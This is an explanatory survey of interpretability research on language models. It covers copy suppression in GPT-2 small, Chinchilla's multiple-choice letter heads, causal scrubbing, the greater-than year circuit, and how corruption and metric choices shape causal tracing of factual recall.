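Wang and colleagues guessed that head 10.7, one of their two negative name movers, hedges the model's predictions. Since all their prompts called for a name, their experiments could not show whether the head treats other words the same way. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, studied the same head on OpenWebText, an open replication of the web text that OpenAI used to train GPT-2. They concluded that it mainly makes the model less likely to repeat words from earlier in the text.

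### How copy suppression works

Suppose the text so far is "All's fair in love and". McDougall and colleagues describe three steps:

1. Earlier parts of the model predict a token that already occurs in the text, here "love".
2. At the final token, head 10.7 attends to the earlier "love", because its query reflects the current prediction.
3. The head's output lowers the logit of "love", which leaves more probability for other tokens, such as "war".

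To find out how often this happens, the researchers mean-ablated the head and measured the rise in the loss, the negative log-probability of the actual next token. Half of the head's benefit came from the 5% of tokens where it helped most. In a sample of these, 80% fit all three steps: the model's ten most likely predictions just before the head included a token from the text, that token was one of the two the head attended to most, and it was among the ten whose logits the head lowered most. The researchers read the intermediate predictions with the logit lens, which multiplies the residual stream partway through the model by the unembedding, as if it were the final vector.

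This sample covers only the cases where the head matters most, so they also examined the head's weights, which don't depend on the choice of prompts. For each token in the vocabulary, they calculated what the head would output if it attended only to that token. For 84.7% of tokens, the token's own logit was among the ten that fell most. Many of the exceptions were function words such as "of" and "the".

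They then used each token, as the model's prediction, for the query and compared it with every token as a key. For 95.7% of predictions, the best-matching key was the same token. The match was much weaker when the query came from the current token's embedding instead of a prediction, so the head does not simply attend to earlier copies of the current token.

On real text, a token that received more than 10% of the head's attention was among the ten most suppressed tokens 78% of the time. Often another token was suppressed the most, and in 90% of those cases it was a close variant of the attended token, such as "prison" when the text contained "prisons".

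### Removing everything except the mechanism

McDougall and colleagues next measured how much of the head's effect this account covers. Of the vectors that the head adds up from the tokens it attends to, their ablation keeps only the parts that copy suppression needs:

- It keeps the vectors from the 5% of tokens in the text that the model considers likeliest to come next, and replaces the others with their means.
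- Within each vector, it keeps only the part that lies along the token's own unembedding direction, and only if that part lowers the token's logit.

In the example, this leaves the vector from "love", reduced to its effect on the logit of "love".

The logit difference can't measure the result, because web text has no fixed pair of right and wrong answers. The researchers used the KL divergence, which compares two probability distributions over the whole vocabulary:

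D(p, q) = Σ p(t) · ln( p(t) / q(t) )

Here p(t) is the intact model's probability for token t, and q(t) is the probability after an ablation. The divergence is 0 if the ablation changes nothing. Averaging over the text gives

share preserved = 1 − D(copy suppression kept) / D(whole head ablated)

Both ablations affect only the head's direct path to the logits, which carries most of its effect on the loss. Copy suppression alone preserves 76.9% of the head's effect overall, and 88.1% in the 1% of cases where ablating the head changes the predictions most.

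Copy suppression preserves 82% of the head's effect when measured by the average change in loss, but only 45% when measured by the average absolute change. In an invented example with two tokens, ablating the head raises the loss by 0.3 on one token and lowers it by 0.1 on the other, while keeping only copy suppression raises it by 0.05 on one and lowers it by 0.05 on the other. The two smaller changes cancel in the average, so copy suppression preserves 100% of the effect by the first metric. Their absolute values add up to 0.1, compared with 0.4 for the full ablation, so it preserves 75% by the second.

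Such cancellation matters for head 10.7 because the head's direct effect worsens the prediction almost as often as it improves it. The mechanism explains most of the head's average benefit but less than half of its token-to-token effect on the loss.

The 76.9% also needs a baseline. When McDougall and colleagues applied the same ablations to other heads in the last three layers, many kept more than half of their effect, although none scored as high as head 10.7. Because an unrelated head would not score 0, the 76.9% exaggerates how specific the account is to this head.

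### What remains unexplained

The ablation uses the head's real attention weights for every token it keeps, so it doesn't test whether the model's predictions alone determine those weights. In a stricter test, the researchers left the head's output intact but recalculated its attention to each token from the strength of the model's prediction of that token. This preserved only 25% of the effect. Including related words and fitting a scale and an offset for each token in the vocabulary raised the share preserved to 61%.

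In 39 of the 57 worst failures that remained, the head attended most to a capitalised word. McDougall and colleagues think these are mostly instances of copy suppression their approximation missed, rather than signs of a separate task. Still, part of the query that points away from the predicted token's unembedding clearly affects the head's attention, and they do not know what it represents. They also can't say exactly when the head will act or how strongly.

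Their results do explain how the head treats indirect objects. The name movers predict "Mary", which already occurs in the sentence, so 10.7 attends to it and lowers its logit. When the researchers replaced the name movers' input to the head with activations from three-name prompts, the head attended almost equally to both names, with a difference of 0.08. This suggests that its attention to "Mary" depends on the name movers' prediction rather than the word's grammatical role.

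The same mechanism produces some of the self-repair on this task. Ablating the name movers increased later heads' contributions, and the negative heads 10.7 and 11.10 accounted for 39% of the total increase. McDougall, Conmy and Rushing report in *All's Fair in Love and Love* that 11.10 also performs copy suppression, to a lesser extent.

The original guess about hedging may still be partly right. GPT-2 small is slightly overconfident overall, and removing 10.7's direct effect makes it slightly underconfident. But suppressing repeated words could have this result even if the head formed for some other reason, and McDougall and colleagues leave open why it formed.

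### Suppressing falsehoods or suppressing copies

Given the prompt "Redefine: The official language of Australia is Indonesian. The official language of Australia is", GPT-2 small usually repeats the false answer. Ortu and colleagues found that heads 10.7 and 11.10 favour the true answer on such prompts, and suggested that these heads suppress the copying of false answers.

Campregher, Chen and colleagues first repeated the experiment in *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (2025). Multiplying the heads' attention to the false answer by 5 raised the number of true answers from 412 to 5,032 out of 10,000. This result fits either account, because the copied answer is always false in these prompts.

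They then put the true answer in the first sentence, so that copying it would be correct. The share of true answers fell below 90% when they multiplied the heads' attention by 5, and below 70% when they multiplied it by 10. Strengthening the heads should have made little difference if the heads suppressed only falsehoods, so the heads evidently suppress copied answers whether they are true or false.

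Many of the prompts also contained the true answer in the subject's name, as in a question about who makes the Apple Watch. With attention multiplied by 10, the model gave the true answer on 71% of these prompts but on only 23% of the others. Much of the apparent recall of facts could therefore be copying from another part of the prompt. Campregher and colleagues needed only prompts in which the copied answer was true, not web text, to distinguish recall from copying.

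### The correct letter heads in Chinchilla

*Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz et al., 2023) studies a similar question in a much larger model, DeepMind's Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters and 80 layers of 64 heads each. The researchers gave it multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a benchmark covering academic and professional subjects. Each prompt labels four answers A to D and ends with "Answer: (", so the next token should be a letter. The researchers wanted to know how the model gets from the right answer's text to its letter.

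Their metric was the logit of the correct letter minus the mean logit of all four letters. Subtracting the mean excludes parts of the model that only make it answer with a letter. 32 heads and 13 MLP layers accounted for 80% of the total positive direct effect. Patching all 45 from one prompt into another recovered most of the model's accuracy on the first prompt's answer.

The most important heads in this group are the "correct letter" heads. At the final token, they attend to the label of the right answer and raise its logit. A label comes before its answer, so its key cannot contain information about the answer's text. Lieberum and colleagues found that other heads, which they call content gatherers, bring information from the text of the right answer to the final token. The correct letter heads use this information in their queries to select a label.

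The match between query and key could depend on the letter itself ("C") or on its place in the list ("the third item"). To investigate, the researchers collected queries and keys from 1,024 prompts and split each into its average and its deviation from the average. Writing *q̄* and *k̄* for the averages and *δq* and *δk* for the deviations, the match is

*q* · *k* = *q̄* · *k̄* + *δq* · *k̄* + *q̄* · *δk* + *δq* · *δk*

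Only the last term carried useful information about which answer was right. The researchers then used singular value decomposition, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. Three directions captured about 65–80% of the variation in the queries and keys, and restricting the heads to them did not reduce performance on the questions. The keys for the four labels formed tight clusters at the corners of a tetrahedron, and the queries for each answer pointed towards the matching corner.

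The deviations of four points from their average never span more than three dimensions, so finding only three directions doesn't show whether the corners represent the four letters or the four list positions. Lieberum and colleagues therefore changed the prompts and tested the three directions again.

| Change to the prompts | Result |
|---|---|
| Periods or semicolons instead of line breaks, or no introductory sentence | No significant difference |
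| Random capital letters as labels, such as O, E, B, P | The three directions recover a third to a half of the loss |
| Numbers 1 to 4 as labels | The model performs poorly, and the heads appear to contribute nothing |

With random letters, the queries and keys still pointed in roughly the same directions as before, but their deviations from the average were smaller. The heads seem to use both the letter's place in the list and its identity. They may instead use only the place, but represent it more strongly for A to D because the model saw such lists far more often in training. The test with numbers is harder to interpret because the model struggled with the task and the researchers had to change the prompt format.

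They summarised the heads in a few lines of pseudocode that find the item with the right number and copy its label. The pseudocode describes the heads well on ordinary questions but only approximately on relabelled ones. The researchers found largely the same units on a synthetic multiple-choice dataset, but did not test them on general text. Choosing letters may therefore be one instance of a broader behaviour in these heads, as lowering the logit of "Mary" was in head 10.7.

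### Causal scrubbing

*Causal Scrubbing* (Chan, Garriga-Alonso and others, Redwood Research, 2022) offers a general way to test claims about what a unit does. Such a claim implies that some differences between inputs don't matter for that unit. Researchers can therefore swap the unit's activations between inputs that are equivalent under the claim, and check whether the model's behaviour persists.

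A hypothetical unit lowers a name's logit by 2 whenever the model predicts that name and the name already occurs in the text. In each of these prompts, the earlier layers predict "Mary".

| Prompt | "Mary" is the indirect object | "Mary" occurs earlier | Effect on the logit of "Mary" |
|---|---|---|---|
| John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to | Yes | Yes | −2 |
| Mary was late, so John phoned | No | Yes | −2 |
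| John's sister's name is | No | No | 0 |

Suppose a researcher claims that the unit responds only to whether the predicted name is the indirect object. If that were true, swapping activations between the phone and sister prompts would change nothing. But putting the activation from the sister prompt into the phone prompt raises the logit of "Mary" by 2, so the claim fails. Now suppose the researcher claims that the unit responds to whether the predicted name occurs earlier. Swapping activations between the milk and phone prompts should then change nothing. It doesn't, so this claim passes the test.

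If the dataset contained only prompts like the one about milk, both claims would pass. The name would always be the indirect object and would always occur earlier, so no swap could distinguish the two claims.

Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of the S-inhibition heads with the same heads' outputs from prompts that had unrelated names in the same positions. This gave a lower logit difference, so the heads pass on more than the position of the repeated name.

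The full method tests a hypothesis about the whole network by making all the swaps the hypothesis permits and measuring how much of the behaviour remains. Redwood Research used it to refine accounts of induction in a small language model and of a network that checks whether parentheses are balanced. Lieberum and colleagues describe their patch of 45 units as essentially a simplified version of it.

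If no two inputs are equivalent under a claim, no swaps are possible and the claim passes automatically. Passing is therefore better evidence when the claim permits many swaps, and it is evidence only about the kinds of input in the dataset. Interchange interventions complement this test by checking whether swaps that should change the output change it as predicted.

### Mixed roles in broad data

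A wide dataset can reveal that a head's role is more general than it looked, but averaging over the dataset can also hide roles. Campregher and colleagues found an example in Pythia-6.9B, a larger model they tested with the same kind of false statements. Head 5 in layer 24 favoured the false answer when the answer was a place and the true answer when it was a language. Across all the prompts, its average effect on the difference between the two logits was 0.03, with a standard deviation of 0.78. Ranking heads by average effect would exclude this head, although it often has a substantial effect on individual prompts.

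In GPT-2 small, the size of the most influential heads' effects also varied with the type of answer, but each head kept favouring the same side. Campregher and colleagues suspect that heads specialise more in larger models, though they compared only two models, from different families.

Researchers often identify induction heads with repeated random tokens, but this narrow test can miss some of them. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) distinguishes heads that copy individual tokens from heads that copy whole concepts. Ablation experiments indicated that the token heads matter for verbatim copying and the concept heads for tasks that depend on the meaning of words. Random sequences have little meaning, so they are poorly suited to finding the concept heads.

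Heads that a repetition test identifies may still act only in some contexts. *France or Spain or Germany or France* (2026) examined induction heads in Llama-2-7b that earlier researchers had found by making the model repeat sentences. In the main experimental condition, which used sentences with lists of alternatives, the heads attended strongly to an earlier mention of the repeated item, but they did not do so in the control sentences. The original test identified heads that can copy but did not show when they do so.

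Other evidence suggests that roles found on narrow prompts can carry over to new tasks. *Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens* (2026) cites research that found components of the indirect-object circuit reused elsewhere. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) broke two of the circuit's heads into finer parts and largely confirmed their roles. Head 8.6 recognises the repeated name and influences where the name mover, head 9.6, attends. The parts that direct 9.6 to "Mary" respond to names, to the contexts around them, and to prepositions and verbs connected with people. These descriptions fit 9.6's role in the milk sentence but would also apply to many sentences without an indirect object.

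## Comparing years in GPT-2 small: many correct answers and a corrupted dataset

The milk sentence and the multiple-choice questions each have one right answer, but "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" has 67, because any two digits from 33 to 99 give a later year. In *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023) traced how GPT-2 small completes sentences like this one. They needed a metric that covers all the right answers and a corrupted prompt that changes which answers are right. They also treated the MLP layers as units, which Wang and colleagues had not done, and found that these layers perform most of the computation.

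### Choosing years that fit the tokenizer

The template is "The [noun] lasted from the year XXYY to the year XX". XX is the century, YY is the start year within it, and the noun is one of 120 words for things that can last, such as "siege" or "dynasty". The prompt stops after the century, so the next token should be the last two digits of the end year.

This only works for years that GPT-2's tokenizer splits into two tokens. It keeps frequent strings whole, including multiples of 100 and years in the 20th century. "1700" is always one token, so the token "17" followed by the token "00" never occurs in normal text. Hanna and colleagues therefore excluded every single-token start year. They also excluded the lowest and highest remaining year in each century, so that every prompt has at least one right and one wrong answer in the usual two-token form. This left 768 start years between 1000 and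 1899.

Supplying the century could have influenced the model's choice, so the researchers also tried the prompts without it. Valid continuations, meaning a late enough century or full year, received 94% of the probability on the 100 most likely tokens.

### Two metrics for a set of answers

With p(y) as the probability of the two-digit number y, the two metrics are

probability difference = Σ p(y) over y > YY − Σ p(y) over y ≤ YY

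cutoff sharpness = p(YY + 1) − p(YY − 1)

Both metrics range from −1 to 1. On 10,000 prompts, GPT-2 small had a mean probability difference of 81.7% and a mean cutoff sharpness of 6.0%. Since the probabilities add up to at most 1, later years must have received between 82% and 91% of the probability on average.

Suppose a model always answers "99" with certainty. Its probability difference is 1, the maximum, for every start year up to 98, although it ignores the start year. Its cutoff sharpness for 1732 is p(33) − p(31) = 0, and the same holds for every start year except 98, where 99 is the next year. Cutoff sharpness can therefore reveal that a model gives a constant answer.

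A model can compare years well and still have a low cutoff sharpness. If it spread its probability evenly over the 67 later years, its probability difference would be 1 but its cutoff sharpness would be only 1.5%. GPT-2 small has a higher cutoff sharpness because it puts more probability on years soon after the start. Its probabilities drop again after 15 to 20 years, perhaps because it has learned how long wars and sieges tend to last.

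In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) generally prefer the logit difference because it may be better at detecting units that work against the behaviour. For this task, however, they used the probability difference because the task has many right and wrong answers. In *Every Component Is a Lookup*, Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026) kept using logits by subtracting the average logit of the invalid years from that of the valid ones. This gives an end year 60 years after the start as much weight as one 5 years after it, whereas summing probabilities gives more weight to years the model predicts more strongly.

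Unlike the logit difference, the probability difference also falls when the model predicts something other than a year.

### Why the corrupted year is 01

For the corrupted prompts, Hanna and colleagues replaced the last two digits of the start year with "01", so 1732 became 1701. On a corrupted prompt, a unit that raises the logits of all years after the start year raises everything from 02 upwards. When its output is patched into a run on the 1732 prompt, it raises the logits of 31 wrong answers (02 to 32) as well as the right ones. Zero ablation would only remove its contribution to the right ones.

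GPT-2 small favours years soon after the start year. For the corrupted prompt, which starts at 1701, those are years such as 1705 and 1710, so patched units are likely to push the model towards answers that are wrong for most start years. If a unit supported all later years equally, the patch would only erase the contrast between right and wrong years. The patch changes less when the original start year is early. For 1703, the corrupted prompt makes only two wrong answers right, 02 and 03.

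The year 01 is also slightly unusual for the model. The heads that read the start year attend to it less when it is 01, so the comparison is weaker in the corrupted run.

Hanna and colleagues recommend corrupted prompts that have the same length as the clean ones, differ in only one or two tokens, and require a different answer to the same kind of question. The model should then use the same circuit for both prompts. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) reports that adding random noise to the embeddings instead can give very noisy results on this task.

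### From the output back to the start year

The researchers used path patching with the 01 prompts and measured the change in probability difference on 490 clean prompts. Their units were the 144 attention heads and 12 MLP layers. They started with each unit's direct path to the logits at the final token. MLP layers 8 to 11 and head 9.1 had the largest effects.

MLP layers can't read the start year from earlier in the sentence, so the next step was to find what feeds these four:

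1. MLP layer 11 relied mainly on MLP layers 8, 9 and 10.
2. MLP layer 10 relied mainly on MLP layers 8 and 9. It affects the logits both directly and through layer 11, so the researchers patched both routes at once.
3. MLP layer 9 relied on MLP layer 8 and head 9.1.
4. MLP layer 8 relied on heads 5.1, 5.5, 6.9, 7.10, 8.8 and 8.11.

Heads 8.8 and 8.11 can feed MLP layer 8 because attention comes before the MLP within each layer. The circuit consists of these seven heads and four MLP layers, along with the heads' weaker direct paths to the logits. Hanna and colleagues continued the search at the start year's position and found that the seven heads get their values mainly from MLP layers 0 to 3 and heads 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5.

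Chen, Plaat and van Stein checked four of these claims without patching. They held the attention weights and neuron activations at their values from one run, which let them divide the credit for an output among the units that contributed to it. They excluded the embeddings and layer 0 units, which contribute strongly to nearly everything. For each claim, at least one of the units Hanna and colleagues had named then ranked in the top four. For example, MLP layer 8 was the largest contributor to MLP layer 9. But of the six heads said to feed MLP layer 8, head 5.5 ranked second and head 8.8 only 31st out of 60. A low rank doesn't refute the patching result, since a unit can contribute little to an activation overall but still supply the part that determines the answer.

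*Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) reports that three other models with about a billion active parameters solve the task almost perfectly. It lists candidate heads in each model by how strongly they attend to the start year but, as its title suggests, such a list can't establish that the heads matter for the task. In GPT-2 small, Hanna and colleagues identified the heads by patching and only then looked at their attention.

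### What the outputs suggest about each unit

At the final token, the seven heads attend to the start year. To see how they use it, the researchers applied the logit lens to each head's output alone. This shows, for every start year, which end years' logits the head raises or lowers.

The heads raise the start year more than any other token in the vocabulary. "32" is a wrong answer to the 1732 prompt, so the heads probably bring the start year to the final token, where the MLP layers can use it. The MLP layers differ in their outputs and in how they affect the answer.

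| MLP layer | Pattern in its output | Performance lost by patching its direct path | Performance lost by patching its paths through later MLP layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Follows the start year, but without raising all later years | 14% | 39% |
| 9 | Raises years after the start | 28% | 32% |
| 10 | Raises years after the start | 56% | 16% |
| 11 | Raises roughly the first 50 years after the start | Not reported | No later MLP layer |

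The patching results show that MLP layer 8 matters to the comparison mostly through the layers after it, so the logit lens alone might make it look unimportant. The logit lens also skips the final layer normalisation, so the researchers repeated the analysis by patching direct paths and comparing the logits before and after. The patterns were essentially the same, though their size differed.

The same caution applies to how the model represents the start year. Hanna and colleagues plotted the inputs to MLP layer 8 along the two directions in which they vary most, and found the start years in chronological order along a curve. The outputs of head 7.10 showed a similar order, while those of 7.8, a head outside the circuit, did not. This ordering does not establish that the MLP layers use it to compare years, because removing the two directions hardly affected performance. Even removing all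 the start-year information that a linear method could extract from the heads' outputs only lowered the probability difference from 81.7% to 64.7%.

### From a layer to single neurons

MLP layer 10 has 3,072 neurons. Each adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, multiplied by the neuron's activation. Its direct effect on the logit of end year y is therefore, apart from layer normalisation,

effect = a(YY) × w(y)

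where the activation a depends on the prompt and w is a fixed profile over the end years. For 1732 the logits should rise after 32, and for 1760 after 60. A single neuron can make its profile stronger or weaker, but it can't move the point at which the profile rises.

Several neurons together can do this. For example, one neuron might raise the logit of every year after 32, and another the logit of every year after 60. If the first is active for 1732 and the second for 1760, their sum has the right cutoff in both cases.

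Hanna and colleagues patched each neuron's direct path to the logits and found that most had almost no effect. Among the ten most important, one raises the logits of later years whatever the start year. Another contributes nothing for start years from about 10 to 50 and has a distinct pattern for other start years. None of the ten performs the comparison alone, but their sum roughly performs it, and the sum of the top 100 or 200 does so much more sharply.

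*Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) revisits the same layer with learned features as the units. A transcoder is an auxiliary network that imitates an MLP layer with only a few features active at a time. The researchers ranked the features and the original neurons by how much their activations varied across 100 prompts, kept the top few of each, and set the others to zero. A handful of features recovered most of the performance on the probability difference. Matching that took many more neurons. The three features that varied most respond to start years in certain ranges and raise the model's output for later years.

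The advantage disappeared at the 24th feature, which raises all years about equally and made performance drop sharply. Even the full transcoder did not match the original layer. The ranking may also have disadvantaged the neurons, because a neuron whose activation varies a lot can have little effect on the answer. Ranking neurons by their patching effects, as Hanna and colleagues did, might have narrowed the gap.

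### Testing the circuit in both directions

To test the whole circuit, Hanna and colleagues gave the circuit clean input and gave the rest of the model input from the 01 prompts. The probability difference was 72.7%, about 89% of the full model's 81.7%. The circuit separated neighbouring years slightly more sharply, with a cutoff sharpness of 8% compared with the full model's 6%. Extending the circuit back to the early layers left the probability difference almost unchanged, at 71.5%.

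They then corrupted the circuit and gave the rest of the model clean input. The probability difference fell to −36.6%, so the model gave wrong years more probability than correct ones. A model that spread its probability evenly over 02 to 99, whatever the start year, would average 0 across start years from 02 to 98. The negative score is evidence that the circuit matters, but the size of the score probably also reflects the choice of 01, which makes the patched units favour early years.

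Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, found a related effect when they retested the circuit. With 01 as the corrupted year, corrupting only the circuit moved the score further from the uncorrupted model's than corrupting the entire model did, but this did not happen with zero ablation. They concluded that the damage from removing a circuit is not enough to judge its quality.

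The circuit also failed strict tests of whether it matches the full model, contains everything relevant to the task and has no unnecessary edges. About half of its edges could be removed without making it less faithful. It was still more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the full model's edges, so the original search found parts that matter.

Some of the unnecessary edges may come from treating a unit as the same at every token position. The seven heads bring the start year to the final token, and their outputs at other positions may be irrelevant. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) treats each position separately and finds circuits for this task that are about as faithful but have orders of magnitude fewer edges.

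The score also depends on which parts of the model the test corrupts. *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (2024) reports a probability difference of 76.8% for the circuit when all MLP layers keep their clean input, compared with the original 72.7%. The MLP layers outside the circuit may therefore account for some of the missing performance.

### Related prompts

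Hanna and colleagues next tried prompts that keep the two-digit answer but change the wording. On several of these, they again gave clean input only to the year circuit and measured how much of the model's performance remained.

| Prompt | What GPT-2 small predicts | Performance recovered by the year circuit |
|---|---|---|
| "The [noun] started in the year 17YY and ended in the year 17" | Later years, correctly | 98.8% |
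| A price range in dollars, from 17YY to 17… | Higher prices, correctly | 88.9% |
| "1599, 1607, 1633, 1679, 17YY, 17" | Higher numbers, correctly | 67.8% |
| "The [noun] ended in the year 17YY and started in the year 17" | Later years, wrongly | Over 90% |
| "The [noun] lasted from the year 7YY BC to the year 7" | Higher numbers, wrongly | Over 90% |
| "17YY is smaller than 17" | YY itself, wrongly | Not tested; uses other units |

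The circuit transfers well from years to prices. *Beyond Patching* (2026), which compares 12 tasks in GPT-2 small by a different method, also groups the year and price versions together. The number sequence task uses the whole year circuit but also needs other components. Adding MLP layer 7 and heads 6.1 and 7.11 raised the recovered performance from 67.8% to 90.3%.

*Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* and *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) have since listed head 6.1 as part of the year circuit itself. If researchers score an automatic search against that list, the search scores lower for leaving out head 6.1, even though the original circuit leaves it out too.

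The correct answers to the fourth and fifth prompts are smaller numbers, but the circuit still makes larger ones more likely. Corrupting its units on these prompts improves the model's answers. This could not have been found with the original dataset, because the correct answer to every prompt in it was a later year. A circuit that favoured larger numbers only when a later year was appropriate would have scored the same as one that favoured them on every prompt with this format.

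The circuit is active even when the next number needn't be higher or lower than the last. Given a short sequence of random four-digit numbers from the same century, GPT-2 small mostly continues with a higher number than the last one, and Hanna and colleagues traced this to the same circuit. The preference fades as the sequence grows, and by 20 numbers the model predicts lower numbers about half the time.

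On other numerical prompts, the model uses different heads and MLP layers. Given "1695, 1697, 1699, 1701, 1703, 17", it often predicts 04 instead of 05. It also does not use the year circuit on "17YY is smaller than 17", where favouring larger numbers would give a correct answer.

Hanna and colleagues place the mechanism somewhere between memorisation and a general ability to compare numbers. The heads could be passing the start year to MLP layers that have memorised which two-digit numbers are larger. The transfer to prices is compatible with this, since the same memorised numbers would work there too. The failures on smaller-than prompts are evidence against a general mechanism. But the model does more than recall fixed sentences, because it finds the relevant number in several contexts and applies the same comparison to it.

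## Factual recall: how the corruption and the metric move the result

Hanna and colleagues could corrupt a year by changing one token, and they knew which answers the change made wrong. The subject of a fact is harder to replace. In "The Space Needle is in downtown", the name takes several tokens, so a matched prompt needs another landmark with the same number of tokens. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, added random noise to the subject's embeddings instead. They concluded that MLP layers in the middle of the network store facts about a subject and supply them at the last token of its name. Later experiments varied the corruption, the number of layers patched together and the metric, and each choice affected how strong the evidence looked.

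### Causal tracing with noise

GPT-2 XL has 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters. Meng and colleagues collected 1,000 prompts that it completes with the right fact, such as "Seattle" for the Space Needle, and compared three runs on each:

1. In the clean run, they saved all the activations. The right answer had an average probability of 27.0%.
2. In the corrupted run, they added Gaussian noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens, with a standard deviation three times that of ordinary token embeddings. The average probability fell to 8.5%.
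3. In the last run, they used the noised embeddings again but restored a chosen activation to its clean value.

An activation's effect is the amount of probability it restores. Meng and colleagues called this method causal tracing. It is a form of denoising that uses noised embeddings instead of a corrupted prompt.

In the first experiment, restoring the residual stream at one token position and one layer had a large effect at the final token in the last layers, as expected, because the model's prediction comes from there. It also had a large effect at the last token of the subject in the middle layers. Restoring layer 15 at that token raised the probability of the correct answer by 8.7 percentage points, almost half of what the noise had removed.

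The researchers also restored the outputs of attention and MLP layers separately. Restoring a single layer's output made almost no difference, so they restored ten neighbouring layers at once. At the last subject token, the best window of MLP outputs raised the probability by 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 points for attention outputs.

In a further test, they restored the residual stream at that token while freezing the MLP outputs there at their noised values. Restoring the lowest layers now had almost no effect, but restoring higher layers worked nearly as well as before. The early activations therefore seem to matter because the middle MLP layers then process them. Freezing the attention outputs instead did not produce this difference between lower and higher layers.

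From this, Meng and colleagues proposed that the middle MLP layers take in the subject's name and output facts about the subject, which attention then carries to the final token. They also conjectured that any of the middle MLP layers could store any given fact equally well.

These results are averages, and some facts don't fit them. When the model recalls who developed Windows Media Player, the decisive token is "Windows" rather than the last token of the name. The average pattern stayed much the same when the researchers also corrupted the token after the subject, or matched the noise to the mean and covariance of real embeddings. But with a third of the usual standard deviation, the noise did too little damage for them to measure the effect of restoring an activation.

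### Replacing the subject

Zhang and Nanda repeated the experiment on GPT-2 XL with real subjects in both runs. They assembled 145 pairs of prompts with the same number of tokens but different answers. For example, replacing "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "The Colosseum is in" changes the answer from "Paris" to "Rome". For comparison, they also corrupted the prompts with the noise Meng and colleagues used. In both cases, they restored MLP outputs at the last subject token, five layers at a time.

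The effects peaked clearly near layer 16 with noise, but with replacement the peak barely stood out, whether the metric was probability or logit difference. Across window sizes, the noise peak was two to five times as high as the replacement peak.

Noise doesn't always give the sharper peak. On addition and subtraction in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, replacing the numbers concentrated the effects in fewer MLP layers than adding noise did, by a factor of up to four. On multiplication, the two methods gave nearly the same results. Zhang and Nanda do not claim that the noise results are illusory or inflated.

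The peaks might also differ because the corruptions remove different information. The Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum are both famous landmarks in European capitals. A unit that encodes only this shared information has the same activation for both, so restoring it after swapping one for the other changes nothing. Noise can remove the shared information too, so restoring the unit can then have an effect. If that is the reason, the noise peak includes general processing of the subject, while the replacement peak reflects only what distinguishes one landmark from another.

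### Restoring several layers at once

The height of the peak also depends on restoring several layers together. To measure this, Zhang and Nanda restored each MLP layer by itself and added up the effects of neighbouring layers. The sum for layers 2 to 6, for example, can be compared with the effect of restoring those five layers in one run.

With noise as the corruption and probability as the metric, the joint peak was 1.40 times the summed peak for windows of three layers, 1.75 times for five and 1.59 times for ten. Single layers had only a weak peak, at layer 15. For other combinations of corruption, metric and window size, the joint peak was typically at least 20% higher than the summed peak.

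Zhang and Nanda suggest two reasons. Restoring a whole window may keep corrupted information from re-entering between its layers, or the layers may together perform a step that none can perform alone.

The metric can widen the gap even if the layers don't interact. Suppose the right answer has a probability of 8.5% and each of five layers independently adds 0.2 to its logit. Restoring one layer raises the probability by 1.7 points, so the five separate effects add up to 8.5 points. Restoring all five adds 1.0 to the logit and raises the probability by 11.7 points, 1.4 times as much. This can't fully explain the gap, because the gap was not limited to probability.

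Wide windows can also move the peak. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, traced facts in GPT-J, which has 28 layers. A ten-layer window centred near layer 1 is cut off at the start of the model and restores only layers 1 to 5, while one centred on layer 5 restores layers 1 to 10. The wider patch tends to have the larger effect, which favours layer 5 over layers 1 to 4. With narrower windows, the effect peaked near the first or last layers for more of the facts.

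A ten-layer result therefore describes the window as a whole, not the layer at its centre. Zhang and Nanda recommend starting with single layers and using windows only if the individual effects are small, as they were for Meng and colleagues. The test with frozen MLP layers is less open to this objection because it restores one state at a time, though it still uses noise as the corruption and probability as the metric.

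### Which indirect-object heads each method detects

Nobody knows the full mechanism of factual recall in GPT-2 XL, so it is hard to tell which corruption gives the better answer. Zhang and Nanda therefore ran the same comparison on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, where they could check the results against the published circuit. They corrupted only the second "John", either by replacing it with "Mary" or by adding noise to its embedding, and restored one attention head at a time. They counted a head as detected if its effect was more than two standard deviations from the average over all heads.

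| Corruption | Metric | Name movers | S-inhibition heads | Duplicate token heads | Negative name movers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement | Logit difference | 9.9 | 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | None | 10.7, 11.10 |
| Replacement | Probability | 9.9 | 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | None | 10.7 |
| Replacement | KL divergence | 9.9 | 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | None | 10.7, 11.10 |
| Noise | Logit difference | 9.9 | 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | 3.0 | 10.7, 11.10 |
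| Noise | Probability | None | 7.9, 8.6 | 3.0; 0.10 with the wrong sign | 10.7, 11.10 |
| Noise | KL divergence | None | 7.9, 8.6 | 0.10 with the wrong sign | 10.7, 11.10 |

Every combination also detected the induction head 5.5. All the detected heads belong to the published circuit, but no combination found more than eight of its 26 heads. No combination detected two of the three name movers, 9.6 and 10.0, although they write the answer directly into the logits.

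The heads the researchers found depended on which names they corrupted. When they corrupted both names in the opening sentence instead of the second "John", five of the six combinations found all three name movers. The exception, replacement with probability as the metric, found only head 9.9. None of the six found any S-inhibition heads. Corrupting the second "John" traces the signal about which name repeats, while corrupting the opening names traces the names the model copies.

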